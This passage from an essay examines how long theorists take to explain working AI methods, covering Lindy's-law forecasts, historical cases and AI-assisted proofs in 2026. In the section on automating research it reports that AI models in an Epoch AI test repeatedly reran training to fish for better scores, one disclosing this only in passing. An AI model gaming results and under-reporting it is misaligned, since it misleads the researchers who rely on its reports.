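There is little theory to carry over. Byrnes points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's six or so layers do. They understand the brain's reward system better. Transformer notes that Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning, a method closely related to Q-learning, in the 1980s, years before anyone realized that the brain's dopamine system uses it.

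Byrnes thinks that a brain-like system could learn from scratch to do what people do with a thousandth of the computing power companies used to train language models in 2022, and that a gaming graphics card might be enough. Getting from the first clearly relevant result to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research and zero to two calendar years. Until that first result, hardly anyone would pay attention, because language models would do everything better.

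His argument for the speed is that imitation and trial and error progress differently. A language model gets far quickly by imitating people, and then has less left to imitate. A system that has to work everything out for itself struggles for a long time, but whatever gets it to human level should also take it further. AlphaZero, for example, needed little extra work to go from good human play to far beyond it.

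His critics have several replies:

- The cortex and the transformer may be doing much the same thing, building a large predictive model. Human-level AI would then be a language model with some additions.
- Several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Byrnes's supporters answer that the limit could belong to the whole approach.
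- The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card.
- Breakthroughs that are worth a fortune rarely lie undiscovered for long and then arrive all at once. Byrnes concedes this but cites exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases.

Nobody knows how many of a brain's connections a program would have to copy, which weakens the third objection. But Byrnes's estimates depend mostly on his own view of what the brain computes. The cortex is good evidence that another learning algorithm is possible, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm is simple or that development would be fast once someone found it.

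### Lindy's law and the date of the next shift

Astral Codex Ten estimates how long the next paradigm might take from a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If T years have passed since the last big advance,

P(wait longer than t) = T / (T + t)

The formula follows if today is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last advance and the next. When a fraction u of the interval has passed, the whole interval is T/u and the remaining wait is T/u − T. The wait is longer than t when u is below T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t).

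The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the median wait is nine years, and there is a 25% chance that the next comparable advance comes within three. This is the basis of Scott Alexander's argument that a new paradigm needn't be far off. The figures are sensitive to the starting event, however:

| Last comparable advance | Years since | Chance within 3 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 2 years |
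| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 4 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 16 years |
| Multilayer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 59 years |

The dates are Alexander's. He would reply that the choice isn't arbitrary, because it depends on how large a change one thinks is necessary. LeCun wants to replace language models but may keep deep learning, which suggests using 2017. That is reasonable, but the formula then turns a judgment about the size of the change into a date and adds little other evidence. People also recognize paradigms late. If JEPA turns out to be the successor, the next advance came in 2022, and somebody still has to make it work.

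A single interval is also very little data. One can use more by assuming that advances arrive at a constant, initially unknown average rate. After n advances in S years, the chance of waiting longer than t years for the next one is about (S/(S + t))ⁿ, which reduces to Alexander's formula when n is 1. Counting deep learning and the transformer as two advances in the 59 years since 1967 gives a 9% chance of another within three years. Counting the transformer, chatbots and reasoning models as three in the 16 years since 2010 gives 40%. Even with the extra data, the estimate depends heavily on what people count as an advance.

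Growth in the number of researchers could shorten the wait. If the number doubles every three years, the field now does eight times as much work a year as it did in 2017, and would match all its work since then in another 2.7 years. So if we measure the time since 2017 by work done instead of calendar years, the median wait drops from nine years to 2.7. But if the next paradigm also takes eight times as much work to find, the median returns to nine. Alexander thinks these effects usually cancel out, but that AI research has grown unusually fast, so Lindy's law should overestimate the wait.

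However, most of those researchers work on language models. Alexander himself expects companies to avoid risky alternatives as long as scaling works, which would slow the search. Companies seem to be hedging more than he expects. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new designs. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, puts the chance at roughly 50% that one or two big ideas are still missing.

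A 25% chance within three years is a defensible guess, but so are 10% and 40%. The formula also gives a 10% chance that the wait that began with the transformer will last more than another 81 years. It is better support for Alexander's main point, that needing a new paradigm doesn't mean human-level AI is far off, than for any particular date.

### How much time theorists would have

ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks a successor would spread faster, because most of that time went into building computing power that companies now have. This may be too optimistic for world models, which also need data that nobody has collected at scale. To collect it, startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their heads, the publication Transformer reports.

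According to Alexander, companies would turn to proposals they already have. Theorists could therefore start studying the likely candidates now, as they have with JEPAs. They would have at least as long as it takes to develop one into a product, but they might prepare for the wrong one.

In Byrnes's account, at most two years remain once the new approach starts to look important, so the work would have to be done before then, while it still seems irrelevant. He proposes studying the brain because he expects the algorithm to come from there. But he also says that a complete theory of the cortex could be turned into a working simulation. If so, people who understood the learning algorithm well enough to make it safe might already be close to building it. They would also need to work out what goals this training would give a system, the part of the theory that worries him most.

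## How long past gaps took to close, and whether AI shortens them

Two years would be an unusually short time to explain a new way of building AI. Theorists have taken anywhere from about a year to more than fifty years to explain methods that already worked. Hopfield networks, the certainty factors used in expert systems, and the simplex method illustrate this range and some of the reasons for it.

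### Hopfield networks

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, described a network that recalls an entire memory from a part of it. The network has N units, each set to +1 or −1, and every unit connects to every other. To store a list of patterns, one gives the connection between units i and j the weight

J(i,j) = Σ x(i) x(j)

where the sum runs over the patterns and x(i) is the value of unit i in a pattern. Units that usually agree therefore pull each other towards the same value. To recall a pattern, one starts the network from a damaged copy and repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of its weighted input, until nothing changes.

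The stored patterns interfere with one another. After dividing by N, each unit's input is a signal of size 1 that favours the right value, plus noise from the other patterns. With P random patterns, the noise has a typical size of √(P/N). With 1,000 units and 100 patterns, this is 0.32, and the noise outweighs the signal in about one unit. With 200 patterns, it is 0.45, and about 13 units take the wrong value. Those units then cause errors in others, and the errors can spread until the memory is lost.

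*Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hopfield used an argument of this kind to estimate that the network could store about 0.14N patterns. The argument doesn't track how errors spread. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky tracked this in 1985 and calculated a limit of 0.138N, or 138 patterns for 1,000 units. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* reports that the network recalls patterns with an error of a few percent up to that limit. Beyond it, the network no longer has stable states that resemble the stored patterns.

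This took only three years, largely because physicists had recently developed methods for spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms pull one another in conflicting directions. *Hopfield models as generalized random mean field models* credits the Hopfield model's success to the discovery that these methods could be adapted to it. Leonid Pastur and Alexander Figotin had independently introduced the same model as a simple spin glass.

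The physicists' calculation wasn't a rigorous proof. Mathematicians began to publish rigorous lower bounds in 1988, and *Capacity of an associative memory model on random graph architectures* (2013) describes proofs that the network can store αN patterns for some α below 0.14. The 0.138 limit applies only to weights set by Hopfield's rule. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner calculated that the best possible weights could store 2N random patterns. Gabrié and colleagues also describe later versions of the network that can store exponentially many patterns, and a related version with links to the transformer.

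### Certainty factors

Expert systems had to draw conclusions from uncertain evidence. In 1975 Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan published the method they used in MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections. Experts gave each rule a certainty factor between −1 and 1. If two rules supported the same conclusion with factors x and y, the program combined them into

x + y − xy

Combining factors of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, gives 0.8. The result never exceeds 1, and the order of the evidence doesn't matter. In a blind test published in 1979, specialists rated the treatment advice MYCIN produced with this method at least as highly as that of Stanford's own experts. But it was unclear what a factor of 0.8 meant. Communications of the ACM describes the confidence estimates of expert systems as the result of arbitrarily assigned rules.

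David Heckerman gave the factors a consistent meaning in 1986. Let λ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For evidence in favour of a conclusion, set

certainty factor = 1 − 1/λ

A factor of 0.6 then corresponds to a ratio of 2.5, and a factor of 0.5 to a ratio of 2. Bayes' rule multiplies the ratios of independent pieces of evidence, which gives 5, and a ratio of 5 corresponds to a factor of 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. MYCIN's formula was therefore a form of Bayes' rule.

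This explanation also exposed two weaknesses. The formula is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the conclusion is true, so two rules that respond to the same symptom count it twice. A factor measures how much the evidence changes a belief, not how strong the resulting belief is. A ratio of 5 raises a probability of 50% to 83%, but a probability of 1% only to about 5%.

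Heckerman's explanation came in 1986, after a lag of eleven years, though J. Barclay Adams had derived part of the scheme from probability theory in 1976. In 1988 Judea Pearl published a fuller treatment of uncertain reasoning. In Pearl's Bayesian networks, developers specify which facts depend directly on which others, so a program can avoid counting the same evidence twice. Leading AI researchers adopted probabilistic methods within a few years, but by then expert systems were in decline. Attendance at AI conferences had peaked in 1986.

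### The simplex method

Linear programming means finding the best value of a linear function within linear limits. A factory might use it to choose how much of each product to make for the highest profit with limited labour and materials. The possible plans form a many-sided shape with one dimension for each product, and if there is a best plan, at least one is at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at one corner and moves along edges to better ones until no neighbouring corner is better.

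In practice, the number of moves the simplex method makes grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. In 1972, however, Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner, or about 10¹⁵ corners with 50 variables. Around 1980, several mathematicians proved that the method is fast on average for random problems, but real problems may be nothing like random ones.

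Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, found a compromise. An adversary picks the worst problem possible, and chance then adds a little noise of size σ to every number in it. The smoothed cost is

the largest value, over all problems, of the average cost over the noise

An algorithm's smoothed running time is its highest expected running time, over all inputs, when random noise of size σ is added to the input. With no noise this is the worst case, and with overwhelming noise it is the average case. Spielman and Teng proved that for a version of the simplex method, the smoothed running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Some problems do make the method very slow, but a small random change to one of them usually produces a problem it can solve quickly.

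The proof gave the right kind of growth but not a realistic number of steps. *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (2025) gives the original bound for d variables and n limits as σ⁻³⁰d⁵⁵n⁸⁶, apart from a constant factor. For 10 variables, 20 limits and a noise level of 0.01, this is about 10²²⁷ steps, although the shape these limits define has at most 184,756 corners. Two decades of improvements lowered the bound for this case to about 38,000 steps, again ignoring the constant.

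The explanation is now in dispute. Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* that fewer than 0.1% of the numbers in most real problems are nonzero, but smoothed analysis adds noise that makes all of them nonzero. Smoothed analysis also gives better guarantees when there is more noise, while software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. In one well-known test problem, randomly changing the numbers in a single limit by 0.1% makes the original solution break that limit by 150% on average.

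Bach and colleagues therefore began by studying textbooks and source code and interviewing developers. They found that good software tolerates tiny violations of the limits and sometimes shifts the limits slightly, and they proved that a simplex method with these features runs in polynomial time. Theorists were still working on the question 78 years after Dantzig's method appeared.

### The table of lags

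The table adds these cases to the earlier ones and sorts them by the four grades of theory:

| Method or finding | Worked by | What theory delivered | Grade | Reached | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machines | 1992 | Reason to prefer wide margins | Guiding design | Late 1960s | Theory came first |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Fitted curve for reinforcement learning | Describing | 2025 | 1 |
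| Reasoning models | 2024 | Shape of the curve, in a simplified model | Deriving | 2026 | 2 |
| Hopfield network | 1982 | Storage limit | Deriving | 1985 | 3 |
| Q-learning with a table | 1989 | Proof that it converges | Deriving | 1992 | 3 |
| Edge of stability | 2021 | Path of training on full data sets | Predicting | 2025 | 4 |
| Perceptron rule | 1957 | Proof that training succeeds if it can | Deriving | 1962 | 5 |
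| Scaling laws for language models | 2020 | Exponent from text statistics, in small models | Predicting | 2026 | 6 |
| Large image networks | 2012 | μP's rules for width | Deriving | 2020 | 8 |
| Large image networks | 2012 | Settings for a large language model | Guiding design | 2022 | 10 |
| Certainty factors | 1975 | Meaning in terms of probability | Deriving | 1986 | 11 |
| Large networks that don't overfit | 1995 | Harmless overfitting, in linear models | Deriving | 2019 | 24 |
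| Backpropagation | 1986 | No poor local minima, at infinite width | Deriving | 2018 | 32 |
| Simplex method | 1947 | Fast on random problems | Deriving | About 1980 | 33 |
| Simplex method | 1947 | Fast on slightly noisy problems | Deriving | 2001 | 54 |
| In-context learning in real language models | 2020 | No agreed mechanism | Open | – | 6 so far |

Outside AI, lags can be much longer. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish a general theory of how much work heat can do until 1824. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson gave that theory its modern form around 1850. Engineers improved the engine enormously in the meantime. Simon and colleagues use this history as a precedent for deep learning, and note that thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. The precedent suggests that a theory would be valuable, but the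 112-year lag gives little reason to expect one soon.

### Why an average would mislead

A forecast based on the average lag in the table can be too low because it leaves out the gaps that are still open. Suppose ten puzzles appear in the same year, and theorists solve five of them in 5 years and the other five in 50. After 20 years, the average lag for the solved puzzles is 5 years, but the average for all ten will be 27.5.

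The list is biased in both directions because people remember some gaps better than others. They tend to remember solved puzzles and forget methods that fell out of use before anyone explained them, which makes gaps look shorter than they were. But they also forget gaps that closed within months and remember long ones like the simplex method, which became the standard example of a puzzle because it went unexplained for so long.

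The length of a gap can depend more on the chosen starting date than on anything theorists do. Mathematicians derived the double descent curve for linear regression in 2019, one year after the paper that made the phenomenon famous and 30 years after the first similar observations. Gan and colleagues count 33 years from theory to practice, starting with the universal approximation theorem of 1989 and ending with ChatGPT in 2022. They call ChatGPT the definitive proof of the theorem's potential. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable networks exist, so it is hard to see ChatGPT as its delayed application.

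A gap can also close because researchers lose interest in a question before anyone fully answers it. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists first asked what simple models could represent, then when learning from limited data would generalize, and now ask how to explain the behaviour they observe in large networks. Researchers found a good answer to Breiman's question about overfitting for linear models just as the question was becoming less urgent, because language models see most of their text only once.

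### What the quick cases share

The perceptron, the Hopfield network and tabular Q-learning were small, and each had a definition of a few lines that stayed fixed while theorists studied it. The questions were also precise enough that theorists could tell when they had answered them. They asked whether the perceptron's training ends, how many patterns a Hopfield network can store, and whether the Q-learning table converges.

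A small, fixed method isn't enough to close a gap, though. The simplex method is also easy to define, and theorists knew what they wanted to explain, but they lacked a definition of the problems people actually solve. Each generation proposed a new definition, from random problems to noisy ones to problems that follow the software manual.

This difficulty is worse for language models, because nobody can describe natural text in a way that supports proofs. Many laboratories also keep modifying the models, which is why Gabrié and colleagues compare current networks to "complex, highly evolved natural systems". The methods that solved the Hopfield network have so far worked much better on networks with one or two layers than on deep ones.

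Some narrower questions about language models resemble the quick cases, such as how the best learning rate changes with width and how small transformers learn linear functions from a prompt. Theorists made progress on the linear-function question within two years of GPT-3. I expect short lags for such questions in the next paradigm too, but a much longer lag before theorists can predict what a new model will be able to do.

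### The wave of AI proofs

Almost all the work recorded in the table was done before AI could do research mathematics. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomial maps (The Next Web, *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*). In October OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. By the end of November AI had also settled two famous questions about linear programming.

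The first was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It held that any two corners of a many-sided shape are joined by a path along the edges whose length grows only polynomially with the numbers of variables and constraints. OpenAI proved this false. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that, as a result, no simplex method that visits only exact corners can be fast on every problem, however it chooses its path.

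Huiberts, a co-author of the 2025 analysis of simplex software, expects little practical effect, because the smallest example has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions and real software doesn't stay on exact corners. Still, the result strengthens that analysis. It shows that shifting the limits slightly must help, since a simplex method that does this is provably fast and the textbook version provably isn't. The AI proof sharpened a human explanation within days, but people had already worked out which feature of the software to study.

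The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. People had known polynomial-time methods since 1979, but the number of arithmetic operations in those methods could grow with the number of digits in the data, which doesn't happen in the new algorithm. The result solves an old problem with a new method, but it doesn't explain why the old method works so well.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) illustrates the change in speed. Gil Kalai organized a public collaboration among mathematicians on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and another on the sunflower conjecture, which is about patterns in families of sets, in 2015 and 2016. OpenAI later released answers to both questions on the same day.

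Another result, closer to machine learning, is a proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture of 1995, which concerns the best way to cut a high-dimensional convex shape in two. The conjecture implies strong guarantees about how quickly a random walk explores many probability distributions, which matters for sampling methods in statistics. *ИИ помог доказать 31-летнюю математическую гипотезу многомерной геометрии* (2026) describes how two researchers at Microsoft proved it with AI agents that tried more than 100 approaches. The agents helped find a promising criterion. The researchers noticed that they could apply it repeatedly to improve each previous result, and showed that the errors stayed under control. AI systems working alone with a similar budget failed.

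Proofs can also open gaps. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain logic problems take exponentially long to solve. Researchers had used it to explain why nobody could find faster algorithms for many other problems, and those explanations now need another basis. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on the hypothesis, according to Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

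### From a proof to understanding

The same refutation shows how long it can take experts to understand a proof after AI finds it. Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and that a computer-checkable version existed a day later. Three experts then spent ten days making it readable. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, OpenAI described its results as raw research data and asked outside experts to organize groups to turn them into scientific understanding. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The delay between finding a proof and understanding it can therefore be short when many experts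 care about the result.

Many mathematicians still worry that a solution may not be an explanation. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

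STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for a similar reason. Its 2027 committee thinks AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video of an author explaining it. The public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. If experts have to check twice as many papers, a shortage of their attention may become the new cause of delay.

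AI can help with explanation too. Tom Verhoeff, a retired mathematician in Eindhoven, worked with AI models on a 60-year-old conjecture about rearranging objects by swapping neighbours. Their first proof took about 150 pages. In September 2026 Verhoeff asked Claude Opus 5.5 to start over, and within hours it had two new ideas that led to a proof of fewer than 30 pages, according to IO+'s *How a mathematician watched AI grow from servant to grandmaster* (2026). The new proof divides the arrangements into orderly blocks and connects them, a structure that a person can remember and reuse.

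### Can AI do the rest of the research?

Besides proofs, deep learning theory needs someone to notice a regularity, choose a simplified model that keeps what matters, and test its predictions on real networks. Suppose a gap takes ten years to close, seven to find the right question and three to complete the proof. If AI cuts the proof to a week, closing the gap still takes about seven years.

So far, AI is much worse at this other work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that required models to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. The best method, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, or 15% after accounting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

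Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them better scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. This practice would be especially harmful in a science that depends on measuring small regularities. Newer models, which had probably read the original paper, did better but still didn't match it. That suggests the models are weak at carrying out ideas as well as at having them, though the test covers only one invention.

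In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had some impressive ideas but dropped them based on poor data, then stuck with unpromising ones. They stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but they gave such low scores, 2 and 1 out of 6, that this is unlikely to have changed the verdict.

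Performance on shorter tasks is better and improving fast. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People had already decided what needed doing before they assigned these tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from the end of November, likewise describes agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge the results.

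AI could also widen the theory gap, because it helps people build new networks as well as explain existing ones. Suppose theorists now take four years to explain a finding, and companies release a new generation of models every year. If AI cut that to one year but companies released a new generation every month, theorists would go from four generations behind to twelve.

Forecasts of when AI will take over the remaining work differ by more than a decade. In November 2026 Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He based this largely on how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. In a debate later that month, Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the correction of the Chinchilla constants, gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would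 produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

Patel's argument assumes that progress in mathematics will carry over to AI research. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence that it hasn't yet, but they used models that were no longer the best by November. If Patel is right, the lags in the table are a poor guide to how long the next gap will last, since AI would be choosing the questions as well as answering them. If Erdil's median is right, people will probably keep choosing many of the questions for another decade or more. That is longer than most of the lags for precise questions about small systems, but much shorter than the time theorists have spent on the simplex method.
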